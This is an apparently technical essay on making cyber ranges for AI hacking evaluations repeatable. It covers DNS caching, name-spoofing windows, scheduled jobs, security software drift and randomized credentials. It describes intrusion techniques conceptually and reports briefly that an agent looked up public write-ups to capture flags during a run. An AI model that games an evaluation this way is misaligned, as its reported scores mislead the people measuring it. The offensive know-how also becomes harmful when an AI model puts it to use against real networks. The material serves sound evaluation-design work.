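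A DNS client tries other servers only if it gets no answer. If any server replies that the name doesn't exist, the client stops, even if the next server has the record. A server that is down may therefore do less harm than one that answers before its records are complete.

Short names such as "files" take longer to resolve because Windows appends the domain suffixes on its search list in order. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot DNS client resolution issues* gives an example with six suffixes, only the last of which is correct. In an isolated range, wrong suffixes can be slow because the DNS server may try to forward those queries to the internet. Microsoft's *Forwarders and conditional forwarders resolution timeouts* says that Windows Server 2008 to 2012 waits 8 seconds for remote servers before giving up. If each of five wrong suffixes took that long, Windows would need 40 seconds to reach the right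 one. Designers can avoid this delay by keeping the search list short or by adding a server to the range that answers queries for internet names.

### A query ten seconds too early

DNS clients and servers also cache the answer that a name doesn't exist, to avoid repeating useless queries. Andrews (1998), in *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (RFC 2308), gives the rules. The reply includes a record that describes the whole zone (the part of the namespace that the server is responsible for). This record has its own time to live $t$ and a separate field $m$ for negative answers. If the client or server that caches the answer also has its own limit $c$, the negative answer lasts

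$$\min(t, m, c).$$

On a Windows DNS server, $m$ is one hour by default. ITPro Today's *Controlling Positive and Negative Caching* gives client limits of 5 minutes for Windows 2000 and 15 minutes for Windows XP and Server 2003. Newer versions may differ, so designers should measure the limit on their own machines. If the limit is 15 minutes and the zone's two values are each an hour or more, an early query could have the following effect.

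| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:59:50 | A model on a workstation looks up a file server. The DNS server has no record yet and replies that the name doesn't exist. |
| 10:00:00 | The file server registers its name. |
| 10:05:00 | The model tries again. Windows returns the cached answer without sending a query. |
| 10:14:50 | The cached answer expires, and the next lookup succeeds. |

If the model had made its first query eleven seconds later, it would have found the server immediately. The DNS server's log does not help explain the failure at 10:05, because that query never left the workstation. A program that sends its own DNS queries would bypass the Windows cache and find the name, so two tools on the same workstation could get opposite answers.

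The delay can be longer if the workstations share a caching server. In slides for a DNS conference, Microsoft lists default limits of 15 minutes for its own DNS server, one hour for PowerDNS, three hours for BIND and a day for Unbound. With a one-hour value for the zone, PowerDNS, BIND or Unbound would keep the wrong answer until 10:59:50. A workstation that first queries the caching server at 10:30 would also get the wrong answer, because another machine's earlier query put it in the cache. The name could be missing for half of a two-hour run.

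In a support article on Windows Server 2012 R2, Microsoft describes a similar case in which a client queries a name before an administrator creates it and then can't resolve it until the cached answer expires. The article also reports a bug that made the caching server ignore $t$ and always use $m$. Shortening only $t$ would have had no effect on an unpatched server.

A DNS server can also return a false negative answer for an existing name while it restarts. *NXDOMAIN on DNS server startup* describes a lab test that loaded a Windows DNS server with 62,500 records, so that startup would take several seconds, and repeatedly queried one record while the service restarted. Partway through the restart, the server forwarded a query to the internet's root servers, which replied that the name didn't exist. In an isolated range, the root servers are unreachable, so the query would probably fail without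 producing this answer. But a range that simulates the internet with its own root server could reproduce the fault. The risk is small in a range with few records, because they load almost instantly.

Failures to get any answer have a much shorter effect. Andrews lets a caching server cache a server failure for at most five minutes. *Caching Resolution Failures* (Wessels, 2023) later required servers to cache such failures.

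### When DNS finds nothing

If DNS can't resolve a short name, Windows can query the other machines on its subnet. Depending on the version and settings, it uses Link-Local Multicast Name Resolution (LLMNR), which sends the query to a group address, or the older NetBIOS protocol, which can broadcast it. Any machine that has the name can reply. These protocols help small networks that have no DNS server, but they don't verify that the responder has the name.

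Some intrusions depend on this. An intruder who controls one machine on the subnet waits for another machine to look up a name, then falsely claims that name. The other machine connects to the intruder's and may automatically try to log in. The intruder can't read the password from that attempt, but may be able to guess it from the data or forward the login to a server that accepts it.

This works only if a DNS lookup fails while the intruder is listening. Common causes of failure are mistyped names and references to servers that no longer exist. No machine has these names, so only the intruder answers. If a machine on the subnet does have the name, the false answer must arrive before the real one, and whether it does depends partly on host load.

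When a DNS server replies that a name doesn't exist, Windows can move on to the local lookup within milliseconds. If the server doesn't respond, Windows may wait the full 10 seconds, and a program with a shorter limit gives up before the intruder can answer the local lookup. A slow DNS server can therefore reduce the intruder's opportunities with some programs and create them with others that would normally have found a real server.

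Even without such faults, the outcome depends heavily on chance. If failed lookups occur at random, once every 45 minutes on average, an intruder who listens for half an hour has a 49% chance of seeing one, and an intruder who listens for two hours has a 93% chance. A model that stops listening after ten minutes has only a 20% chance, so a tester might wrongly conclude from a few runs that the model can't carry out the attack.

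DHCP has a similar weakness. Droms warns that anyone on the network can set up an unauthorized server and give clients false settings, such as the address of a false DNS server. A client may accept the first offer it receives, in which case the false offer must arrive first. But a client renews its lease directly with the server that issued it. It broadcasts a request only when it starts or reconnects, when it has failed to renew by the time 87.5% of the lease has passed, or when the lease has expired. In a two-hour run with long leases and no restarts, an intruder may never have a broadcast to answer.

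### Fixing addresses and names

| Control | Variation it removes | What the intruder loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved addresses | Which machine gets which address | Almost nothing |
| Long leases | Address changes during a run | Some opportunities to imitate the DHCP server |
| Preloaded DNS records | Late registration | Almost nothing |
| Cleared caches | Outdated and false negative answers | Evidence of which servers a user has visited |
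| Prewarmed caches | Slow first lookups | Some opportunities to give a false answer |
| Static host files | DNS timing for every listed name | False answers and failed lookups for those names |

A reserved address is one that the administrator assigns to a particular machine and DHCP delivers, which Droms calls manual allocation. The workstation still exchanges the usual DHCP messages, so an intruder can observe or imitate them. Many companies already reserve addresses for servers and printers, and an attacker who sees only one run can't tell whether a workstation's address is reserved. Designers who want variety can generate several sets of reservations from a recorded seed. The server normally identifies a machine by its hardware address, so the deployment script must preserve that address when it copies the machine. Configuring addresses by hand on each workstation would also keep them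 constant, but it would remove DHCP and the attacks that use it.

Leases should last at least twice as long as a run, so that machines that renew normally keep their addresses even if the DHCP server fails at the start. A two-hour run therefore needs leases of at least four hours, and Windows DHCP servers use eight days by default. Very short leases make sense only for testing whether a model can cope with changing addresses.

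Preloading the DNS records makes the emulation only slightly less realistic, because most machines in a real company registered their names long before the intruder arrived. Designers should leave dynamic registration on, since machines may still change addresses and some intruders add or alter records. Designers can also lower the zone's negative-caching time so that if a machine looks up a name before it is registered, the failed result is cached for less time.

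A readiness check can cause the fault it's meant to detect. Suppose a script looks up a server every five seconds until it gets a positive answer. If the first query is too early, Windows may return the cached negative answer for the next 15 minutes, and the script will report that a working range is broken. The script should query the zone's authoritative DNS server directly, then clear the other machines' caches, in case they also queried too early, and test an ordinary lookup from each subnet.

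Clearing every DNS cache just before the attacker starts would remove a record of recently visited servers that an intruder could read on a compromised workstation. Designers can avoid this by clearing the caches early and letting the simulated users work for a while before the run. Prewarming the caches with a fixed list of lookups is more repeatable, but records with a 20-minute time to live expire early in a two-hour run. Turning off the cache isn't a good option, because Microsoft doesn't support Windows clients in that configuration.

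Static host files are the most repeatable control but the least realistic. Each machine checks a local list of names and addresses before it queries DNS, so an intruder can't redirect a listed name by changing its DNS record or replying to a local broadcast. If the designer lists every name that users request, including those of retired servers, lookups never fail, and the attack that depends on failed lookups no longer works. Host files also can't replace DNS entirely, because Windows finds domain controllers through service records, which these files can't store.

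If an attack path depends on failed lookups, the designer should keep at least one name missing from DNS and have a workstation request it at recorded times. Companies can turn off the multicast lookup with the *Turn off multicast name resolution* policy, and NetBIOS has a separate setting. The designer should record both settings with the results, because a network with both turned off represents a company that has already closed this path.

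## Scheduled tasks, simulated users and security software

Failed lookups often come from scheduled jobs, which are programs the operating system starts at set times. Windows and Linux also run many jobs of their own, such as policy refreshes, software updates and virus scans. A job's effect on a run depends largely on the job's phase, which is the point in its cycle when the run begins or the attacker arrives.

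### The chance of seeing a job

If a job repeats every $T$ minutes and an attacker starts watching at a random phase and continues for $w$ minutes, the chance of seeing it is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{T}\right).$$

An attacker that watches for five minutes therefore sees a job that runs every fifteen minutes a third of the time. If it behaves identically in ten runs, it has a 96% chance of seeing the job in one to six of them, a range wide enough to make one model look much better than another.

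Many jobs leave a temporary trace, such as an open login session. If the session lasts $d$ minutes, the chance of seeing it rises to $\min(1, (w+d)/T)$. With a four-minute session, the same five-minute watch succeeds 60% of the time and a single glance 27%.

A memory snapshot can fix the phase, as with directory replication, by resuming a job's cycle at the same point each time. The job might then first start at minute 24 of every run. An attacker that reaches the machine at minute 20 and watches for five minutes always sees this job, but one that arrives at minute 25 never does, even though the two may differ only in how long their models take to respond.

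### Group Policy refreshes

According to Microsoft's *Group Policy refresh interval for computers*, a Windows machine checks for new policy every 90 minutes plus a random 0 to 30 minutes. The random delay keeps machines from contacting the domain controllers all at once. The interval averages 105 minutes, so a machine in a long-running network has a 57% chance of refreshing in any given hour. Domain controllers refresh every five minutes, according to Microsoft's *Group Policy refresh interval for domain controllers*.

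An intruder who gains control of a policy can use it to change other machines, but has to wait for each one to refresh. In a company with 20 workstations that refresh at independent times, the average wait is about 5 minutes for the first workstation to refresh and about 53 minutes for any particular one.

Policy changes take longer to reach workstations in a freshly booted range, because Windows also applies policy at startup, so machines that boot together start their refresh timers together. If the operators then wait half an hour before starting the run, the workstations first refresh 60 to 90 minutes into it. An intruder who changes a policy at minute 20 waits at least 40 minutes for the first workstation to apply it. A model could reasonably give up on an approach that would have worked within minutes in a real company.

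Operators can avoid this by saving a snapshot after the timers have spread out, or by shortening the interval. Microsoft doesn't recommend short intervals for production networks, but its *Group Policy Processing* says they may be useful in test or demonstration settings. An interval of zero makes a machine refresh every seven seconds, so an administrator who wants to stop background refreshes has to use a separate policy.

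Policy refreshes can also undo an intruder's changes. Microsoft's *Tip*, a short guide to refreshes, says that Windows reapplies security settings every 16 hours even if the policy hasn't changed. If an intruder weakens one of these settings, Windows may restore it during the run. If runs start at random points in the 16-hour cycle, about one two-hour run in eight will include a reapplication.

### Linux timers and package updates

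On Linux, systemd can start recurring jobs through timers. By default, it may start a job up to a minute late so that it can wake the processor once for several jobs. The position within that minute differs between machines but stays the same on each one. A timer can also have a random delay, which systemd redraws before each start.

Another setting keeps that delay constant by deriving it from the machine's identifier, the user ID of the service manager and the timer's name. Restoring a machine with the same identifier reproduces the delay. If a deployment script generates new identifiers for each run, the delays change unless the script derives the identifiers from a recorded seed. If the script gives ten machines the same identifier, they get the same delay and start the job together.

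A systemd timer can also catch up on a job missed while the machine was off, starting it once however many times it came due. Ubuntu's package updates use both the random delay and the catch-up. Debian's *apt-daily.timer*, from the package system that Ubuntu shares, schedules downloads at 06:00 and 18:00 with a random delay of up to 12 hours. Launchpad's *Apt updates that are uniformly spread across all timezones*, the proposal for Ubuntu's schedule, separates downloading from installation so that users can predict when updates take effect. Installation starts at 06:00 with a delay of up to an hour, according to *Setting up automatic security updates with unattended-upgrades*, a guide from the hosting company Kernelhost.

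If a range boots from a week-old disk image, both jobs are overdue. The download job has only a one-in-six chance of starting within a two-hour run, but the installation job starts at a random minute in the first hour after every boot. Ubuntu's *Automatic updates* warns that this catch-up can delay or block other package work on virtual machines started for a quick task. If a model begins by installing a tool on its own Linux machine, the package system may be busy and the command may time out.

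In an isolated range, the installation job usually has nothing new to install. If the range includes a local copy of the package servers, the job may fix the weakness that the attack needs. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu restarts most affected services automatically after an update, which can disconnect an intruder who came in through one of them.

Some scheduled jobs never start in a short run. The systemd manual describes laptops that should back up weekly but wait a fixed four days after each boot, so they never back up if their owners restart them more often than that. Similarly, in a range that boots afresh for each two-hour run, a job never starts if its fixed delay after boot is longer than two hours. A newer systemd setting avoids this by keeping the job's scheduled time the same across restarts.

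### Windows maintenance and virus scans

Microsoft's *Automatic Maintenance*, written for Windows 8 and Server 2012, describes a session that combines updates, disk defragmentation and virus scans. Windows runs it when the computer is idle and stops it when a user becomes active. A simulated user who is always active therefore delays maintenance, while an unused workstation on the same host may start defragmenting its disk and slow down the others. Windows runs overdue critical tasks at the next idle moment, so a run started from an old image may begin with several of them pending.

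By default, Microsoft adds a random delay of up to four hours to the daily start time. Disabling the policy for this delay removes the delay, but leaving the policy unconfigured does not.

Microsoft Defender Antivirus starts its scheduled scan at 2:00 a.m. by default, according to Kapil Arya's *Specify the time of day to run a scheduled scan*, which reproduces Microsoft's policy text. Sources differ on the length of the window within which that start time is randomized. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must randomize scheduled task times* (2026) gives a default of up to four hours, as does *Randomize scheduled task times*, another copy of the policy text. But an edit to Microsoft's *Set-MpPreference* (2025) gives 30 minutes when administrators configure neither of the two relevant settings. Designers should set the time and the window explicitly, because the default may depend on the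 version.

Microsoft illustrates the benefit of randomizing scan start times with a group of virtual machines on one host. Starting every scan at exactly 2:00 would make the schedule repeatable but overload the disk. Giving each machine its own fixed time, perhaps ten minutes after the previous one, is better because it spreads the load and is still repeatable.

The table shows the phase formula applied to a network that has been running continuously, assuming a two-hour run that starts at a random time of day.

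| Job | Default timing | Chance that it starts during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Group Policy refresh, workstation | Every 90 minutes, plus up to 30 | 100% |
| Group Policy refresh, domain controller | Every 5 minutes | 100% |
| Reapplication of security settings | Every 16 hours | About 12% |
| Ubuntu package download | 06:00 and 18:00, plus up to 12 hours | About 17% |
| Ubuntu package installation | 06:00, plus up to 1 hour | About 8% |
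| Windows maintenance | Once a day, plus up to 4 hours | About 8% |

If every run starts at 9:00 instead, the package installation never starts during a run, but the package download still starts in a sixth of runs. Testers who move their runs from the morning to the night can therefore change the range without editing a file.

### Jobs that imitate employees

Designers also add jobs on purpose, because a network without employees lacks much of what an intruder looks for. If nobody signs in to a workstation, its memory holds no employee credentials, and nobody is there to open the intruder's mail or mistype a server's name.

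Game of Active Directory (GOAD), the practice network that Happe and Cito used, has two accounts for this purpose. According to its public documentation, a job under each account repeatedly sends a request that an intruder on the same subnet can answer falsely, about every three minutes for the first account and about every five for the second. The first account's password is weak enough to guess from the captured login data. The second account belongs to an administrator, and an intruder can forward its login to another server. Without these jobs, neither credential would be available in this way, even if every machine, account and setting stayed the same.

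With such short intervals, the phase hardly matters, because anyone who listens for five minutes sees both requests. This makes GOAD convenient for practice but removes most of the wait. A model that always stops listening after five minutes never misses a request in GOAD, but it would usually miss one in a company where a name is mistyped once an hour.

A scheduled job can also be the weakness. If a privileged account runs a script every 15 minutes and an ordinary user can edit that script, an intruder's edit takes effect at the next run, 7.5 minutes later on average. A model that checks only once, one minute after the edit, has a 7% chance of seeing a result and may treat the edit as having failed.

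GHOSTS, an open-source system from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, imitates employees in more detail. A program on each machine follows a timeline, a file that lists which applications to use, during which hours and with what pauses. The program can browse websites, write documents and send mail using real applications, so it leaves the same kinds of sessions, caches and files that an employee would.

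Two runs of the same timeline can differ. The program may choose a website at random from a list, and a slow page delays whatever comes next. If a simulated user performs 40 activities one after another, with durations that vary independently by a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the user typically finishes about 32 seconds early or late. But if a busy host adds 5 seconds to every activity, the user finishes 200 seconds late. Starting important activities at set clock times prevents these delays from accumulating.

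Simulated users also affect the defenders, because the users' logins and downloads produce log entries that can hide an intruder's. Nyberg and colleagues measured the effect of the simulated users in their own range.

### Security software that changes between runs

Most companies run security software on their computers, so a realistic range should too. An endpoint detection and response product records what programs do on each machine, reports it to a central service and blocks activity that looks like an attack. The administrator sets some of its rules, but commercial products also decide automatically what to block, and customers can't see how.

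Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, found that this automatic behavior can change greatly within days. They installed one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on an eight-machine version of GOAD and attacked the network 20 times over nine days using NodeZero, an automated program made by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

The experiment was meant to compare two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, as defenders. In each of four pairs of trials, NodeZero first attacked the network with no added protective policies, which gave both models the same baseline. Each model then chose policies in one to three rounds, each followed by a new attack.

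Defender XDR can contain a user by blocking the account's connections to other machines. A baseline attack on 18 May produced 111 containment events, and another on 20 May, with the same settings, produced 991. New types of containment event also appeared during the nine days. The defending models' choices can't explain the difference between two baselines, and the models settled on the same three policies in six of the eight trials. Prinos and Brush attribute the change to the product's automatic layer, which they say evolved during the experiment.

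That explanation is plausible, but alerts left over from earlier attacks could also account for much of the difference. They stayed in Microsoft's cloud service and raised the machines' risk ratings, which made the product respond more aggressively. In early trials, it stopped NodeZero so quickly that several runs in a row recorded almost nothing. After the second pair, the researchers began clearing the alerts and risk ratings between runs, and the last two baselines produced only 2 and 71 containment events. NodeZero's own actions also varied between runs. The dates are uncertain too, because the paper's table lists the 991 events under the first pair and the 111 under the second.

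The variation continued after the researchers started clearing the alerts. In the fourth pair, Cisco's model did nothing except leave one protection off, so the baseline and the next attack faced essentially the same policies. Containment events still rose from 71 to 924. Some state from earlier attacks may have remained, because the automated cleanup couldn't release contained users and someone had to release them by hand.

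Some of this state is outside the range, so operators can restore every virtual machine from a snapshot and still start with a product that retains information from the last attack. The product also applied containment to almost nobody except the user whose account NodeZero first took over, so Prinos and Brush suspect that a different starting account could have changed their results.

The security product's log is an incomplete record of what it did. Defender XDR reports some rule events only once an hour for each process, with the timestamp of the first event. A rule against credential theft fired 55 times, mostly because of ordinary Windows activity. NodeZero recorded 15 actions that the product had stopped, but for two of them the product's log had no matching block within five minutes. Fifteen actions are too few to estimate reliably how often the log misses a block, but testers should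 also record blocked actions on the attacker's side.

### Language models as defenders

A language model that defends the network adds variation that no configuration can remove, because its actions depend on what it observes. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put such defenders into an enterprise range and a military one. Each defender used a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten firewall rules. The attacker then had about five and a half hours, during which the defender monitored for signs of intrusion and responded by blocking addresses, locking accounts or isolating services.

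The attacking model was Claude Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. It took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten enterprise experiments. In the ten military experiments, the defender either won or reached a stalemate. The choice of network therefore seems to have mattered more than the defender's decisions. Even without a defender, the military network was harder to take over. The same team had earlier found that an attacker needed about 48 hours to take all of it, compared with 4 hours for the enterprise network.

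Five groups, two defending models and two networks make 20 combinations, so each apparently ran only once. The experiments can't show how much of the difference between 2 and 12 machines came from the defender's random choices.

A defending model can also change the attack path. If it resets a stolen password, as some companies' systems do automatically, the attacker may have to find another way in. The defender can also open new paths. In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attacker took over the defender's management software and used it to control other machines.

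Operators can still keep the head start the same across runs by letting the model prepare the network once, saving a snapshot and starting many runs from it. As with startup, a few different snapshots would keep some variety. Recording and replaying the defender's later actions is less useful, because if a new attacker takes a different route, the replayed defender will block addresses that the attacker never used.

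### What to turn off and what to keep

Package updates, defragmentation and scheduled scans are usually safe to turn off for a two-hour run. Ubuntu says that disabling automatic updates may make sense on systems whose owners rebuild them from a new image. Turning these jobs off gives the intruder less background activity to hide in and removes the chance to exploit the update process. If an attack path depends on an update, the designer should keep that job and start it at a recorded time. If a job's only problem is that it runs at every boot, turning off its catch-up for missed runs is enough.

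Group Policy refreshes should stay on. Without them, an intruder can't use a policy to reach running machines, and the network no longer corrects settings the intruder has changed. Designers can remove the random part of the refresh interval, but should start each machine's refresh cycle at a different, recorded offset so that the machines don't all refresh together.

Attack paths often depend on jobs that imitate employees, so designers should control when these jobs run rather than disable them. The simplest way is to run each job at the same times relative to the start of every run, but an attacker that always arrives at the same time then gets the same result in every run.

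Seeded schedules are usually better. If a job runs every fifteen minutes and there are ten runs, the designer can space the phases 90 seconds apart. An attacker that arrives at the same minute each time and watches for five minutes will catch the job in three or four of the ten runs, compared with one to six if the phases are random. Even spacing no longer helps if the attacker's arrival time varies by fifteen minutes or more, but seeding still lets the designer test two models on the same ten schedules.

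The range can also start the job a set number of minutes after the attacker reaches the machine. Every attacker then waits the same amount of time, but the range has to detect the arrival reliably, and the simulated employee's timing depends on the attacker. I would reserve this for tests of a single skill.

Operators can block updates to security software and record the version of its detection rules. Prinos and Brush turned off cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft changes it independently of the experiment. Frozen rules make results from different months easier to compare, but they become outdated, so a newer attack may meet less resistance than it would in a company. Open-source products such as Wazuh are easier to freeze because they follow rules that the operator sets, but they don't reproduce the automatic responses of the commercial products many companies use.

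Testers can also turn off Defender XDR's automatic response, but Microsoft turns it on fully by default, so the range would then represent a less typical company. If the product stays connected to its vendor, testers should clear its alerts and release any contained users after each run. They should also mix the models within each batch and repeat a scripted attack at the start and end of each batch. One baseline isn't enough, because two taken a couple of days apart can differ ninefold.

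## Randomized credentials and other generated values

Two copies of a range can contain different generated values even when every scheduled job is under control. The deployment script may give each copy new passwords, and Windows and Linux generate many values of their own. Most of these values have no effect on an attack, but a few determine how much work it takes or whether it can succeed.

### Who generates what

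| Value | Generated by | When | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User passwords | Designer | Deployment | Number of guesses |
| Flags | Designer | Deployment | Usually nothing |
| Host and account names | Designer | Deployment | Which targets look promising |
| Service ports | Designer | Deployment | Whether a quick scan finds the service |
| Encryption keys and machine identifiers | Operating system or service | Installation or first boot | Whether other machines recognize this one |
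| Machine account passwords | Windows | On joining the domain, then periodically | Whether the domain still accepts the machine |
| Memory layout | Operating system | Each boot or program start | Whether some exploits work |

A flag is a secret string that proves an attacker reached a certain place, so one random flag is usually as good as another. Ports need more care, because a quick scan of the thousand most common ports misses a service at least 98% of the time if the designer draws its port uniformly from 1,024 to 65,535. Drawing from ten ports that such a scan covers varies the port without hiding the service.

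A model will probably try a machine called BACKUP01 before one whose name is a random string, so generated names should give the same clues as a real company's names.

Keys can prevent connections when only part of the range is rebuilt. A Linux server normally generates a key at first boot that identifies it to remote clients. If the servers are rebuilt but the attacker's machine is restored from a snapshot containing their old keys, its client software may refuse to connect and warn of an impostor.

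### Memorized answers

Hacking competitions for people faced copied answers long before AI evaluations did. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) describes PicoCTF 2014, a contest for American school students with 3,185 eligible teams. For ten of its challenges, the organizers generated 100 versions with different flags and assigned them to teams at random. A team that submitted the right flag for another team's version had probably copied it. This happened 530 times, across 460 teams. In one challenge, 47 of the 56 copied flags came from an answer on a public programming forum.

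Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues extended the idea to whole virtual machines in *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (2017), because a machine that never changes offers little challenge once its solution is published. SecGen can randomize accounts, passwords, ports, services and vulnerabilities. A scenario file might request any remote flaw that gives access to a user account and any local flaw that then gives full control, so two machines built from that file can require different attacks. This variation suits a class of students, but it makes scores hard to compare unless the designer restricts the choice to flaws of similar difficulty.

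AI agents also copy answers. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags (70%) in a practice lab called Dante. The researchers then discovered that it had retrieved public write-ups, and they could verify only 14 flags (52%) as legitimate. This was one agent in one lab, and it looked the answers up during the run instead of remembering them from training.

A model may have memorized the passwords for the GOAD practice network, because the network's public configuration files contain them. In one of Happe and Cito's runs on this network, the agent obtained encrypted login data for an account and guessed the password from it. A model that had memorized the password could skip both steps.

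Testers can check whether the model relied on remembered passwords by searching the transcript for any it used before they appeared in tool output. Randomizing passwords makes the check clearer, since a remembered password no longer works and the logs show a failed login.

Several recent benchmarks generate secrets for this reason. Liu and colleagues put a random string in a web application's database and credit certain attacks only if the agent can read it. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, generates its hidden strings after its public files are final, so memorizing those files isn't enough. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests whether models can analyze and edit neural networks, regenerates the networks from fresh seeds and rearranges their internal coordinates without changing what they do.

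### How much randomizing changes scores

No one seems to have published scores comparing fixed and random values on the same range. The closest evidence is in *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote 16 small Python challenges into 24 versions each, including the original, and tested 13 model configurations five times on every version. Renaming the variables and functions made little difference, which suggests the models weren't relying on familiar names. Encrypting the text strings and compressing the code reduced the success rate to between 23% and 29%.

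The rewriting preserved what each program did, so the flags presumably stayed the same. A model that had memorized a flag could therefore submit it however unreadable the code was, as long as it still recognized the challenge. If models did still recognize the challenges, memorized flags could account for at most the 23% to 29% of attempts that still succeeded. But Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that strong models could already solve, so the result may not apply to harder ones.

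Randomizing flags and passwords also doesn't remove a model's existing knowledge of the attack method. Jiang and colleagues hide the values that prove success from the agent, but all the vulnerabilities in their ranges are public. Kimi-K3 completed 20% of the attacks when given a network map, and 56% when also told the vulnerability on each target and given the necessary credentials. They caution that part of this gain may reflect the model's prior familiarity with the vulnerabilities.

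### How one password changes the work

Suppose that the designer draws a password uniformly from a list of $N$ entries and an intruder tries the same list in order. The number of guesses $K$ has mean and standard deviation

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = \frac{N+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(K) = \sqrt{\frac{N^2-1}{12}}.$$

With 10,000 entries, the attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,900 and a range from 1 to 10,000. If a login service allows one guess per second and never locks the account, a two-hour run has time for 7,200 guesses. An attacker that spent the whole run guessing would still run out of time in 28% of runs.

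The designer can keep the password secret and make the effort nearly equal across runs by drawing only from positions 4,501 to 5,500. The average number of guesses stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to about 290, and every run takes between 75 and 92 minutes. There are still 1,000 possible passwords, so one remembered from an earlier run has only a 0.1% chance of being right. An attacker that knew the range would need about 500 guesses on average, so the designer has to keep the range secret too.

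This works only if the attacker uses the designer's list in the designer's order. A model may write its own list, perhaps starting with the company's name and the current year. Designers can check each candidate password against several common lists and keep only the passwords that appear at similar positions in all of them.

An intruder who has captured encrypted login data can test guesses on their own computer. At a million guesses per second, the whole list takes a hundredth of a second, so the outcome depends on whether the password is in the list and hardly at all on its position. A generator that usually picks a common word but sometimes produces twelve random characters would make this attack impossible in some runs.

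A similar accident happened in PicoCTF, where one challenge encrypted a message with a key drawn from 256 possible values, and the key zero left the message unchanged. One of the 100 versions got that key, so its teams could read the flag without decrypting anything. More than two thirds of the answers to that version were correct, while in the other versions wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about ten to one. With 100 independent draws, the chance of at least one zero is 32%, so the designers could easily have generated a set with no zero key and never noticed the flaw.

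A second fault made the scoring program remove any final "t" or "d" from a submitted flag, so it rejected correct answers for about one version in 13. Burket and colleagues had solved several versions of every challenge before the contest without finding the problem. Testing five random versions would miss a fault this common 67% of the time, and a tester would need to try 38 versions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Range designers should therefore have a program try the intended attack on every set of values they plan to use.

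Randomizing each account's password independently can also remove an attack path. People often use one password for several accounts, and some of Liu and colleagues' ranges depend on this reuse. If the generator gives every account a different password, an attacker who steals one can't use it on another account. SecGen avoids this problem by letting designers store a generated value and use it in several places.

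### Exploits that work only sometimes

Some intrusions exploit memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it set aside for some data. Taking control of the program often requires the address of a particular piece of code, so operating systems load programs and libraries at random addresses, a defense called address space layout randomization. An exploit that relies on a guessed address may work in one run and crash the program in the next.

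If a program has $M$ equally likely positions and gets a new one after each crash, an attacker needs $M$ attempts on average to guess the position. If the position stays the same, the attacker can rule out each failed guess and needs $(M+1)/2$ on average. With 256 positions, an attacker who can make 256 attempts succeeds 63% of the time if the position changes and always succeeds if it stays the same.

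Ordinary networks contain both new and reused memory layouts. Linux normally chooses a new layout whenever a program starts, but when a running server copies itself to handle requests, the copies keep its layout. Windows keeps its shared system libraries at the same addresses until the next boot. Restoring a memory snapshot also restores the layout of every program that was running, so an address that one attacker discovers would be correct in every later run from that snapshot.

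Memory-layout randomization on modern 64-bit systems usually allows too many possible positions for guessing to be practical, so an intruder looks for a second flaw that reveals an address. If the designer turns off randomization to make runs repeatable, the intruder no longer needs the second flaw, and the target becomes much easier to attack than the real system.

Exploits can be unreliable for other reasons, such as how earlier requests have arranged the program's memory. If an exploit works 60% of the time and otherwise crashes the service, the attack path is blocked in 40% of runs when nothing restarts the service. With automatic restarts and three independent attempts, it is blocked in about 6%. The restart setting should match a real server's, and the tester should log every crash, since the model's output may not identify its own exploit as the cause.

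### Passwords that Windows changes by itself

A Windows machine generates a new domain password for itself every 30 days and registers it with the domain controller. The password doesn't expire, so a machine that has been off for months can still connect with its old one.

Windows also changes the passwords of managed service accounts automatically, every 30 days by default. For group managed service accounts, which several servers can share, domain controllers calculate the password from a secret key, the account's identifier and the date. Restoring the same snapshot with the clock set to the same fictional date therefore reproduces the password, but if the clock follows the real date, the password eventually changes. Windows can also give each machine's local administrator account a random password, store it in the directory and replace it every 30 days by default.

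These password changes can prevent workstations from authenticating to the domain when operators restore machines to different dates. Suppose operators save a snapshot of every machine, let the network run for a week, and then replace only the domain controller's snapshot with a newer one. When they next restore the network, any workstation that changed its password during that week returns with the old one, which the newer controller may reject. If it does, users see an error saying that the trust relationship between the workstation and the domain has failed.

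With a 30-day cycle and independent phases, each workstation has a 7 in 30 chance of this mismatch. In a domain with 20 workstations, between four and five have it on average, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The same faults appear in every run from that set of snapshots, so the broken range looks consistently difficult.

The damage is often smaller if the controller has the older snapshot. A Windows machine stores its current and previous passwords, so it can usually fall back to the one the controller has. If the machine has changed its password twice since the controller's snapshot, neither stored password will work.

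An intruder can mistake a machine password mismatch on a server for a bad user password. The domain controller encrypts each Kerberos ticket with a key derived from the target server's machine password, so a server that has only an older password can't read the ticket. A correct user password then fails on that server but works elsewhere. Cached logins may still work on an affected workstation, which makes the fault harder to recognize.

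The local administrator password stored in the directory may likewise not match the one on a workstation restored from an older snapshot. An intruder who gains permission to read the directory entry may then get a password that doesn't work. Recent Windows versions can detect the rollback and set a new password, but the intruder may already have read the old entry.

These mismatches are rare when operators save the whole network together. Even if a script saves 37 machines at 20-second intervals, with the controller last, about one snapshot set in 200 would contain a mismatched machine password. If one server needs a repair, the operators should start the full network, make the repair and save every machine again.

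Turning off machine password changes during a two-hour run has little effect, because a given machine would change its password in only about 0.3% of runs. However, correcting the clocks by more than 30 days after a restore makes every machine's password overdue. The machines may then change their passwords early in the run, which invalidates any copy that the designers left for an intruder to find. In a longer evaluation, designers should keep the changes and trigger them at recorded times, since a real intruder who stays for months must cope with them.

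### Seeding, recording and hiding the values

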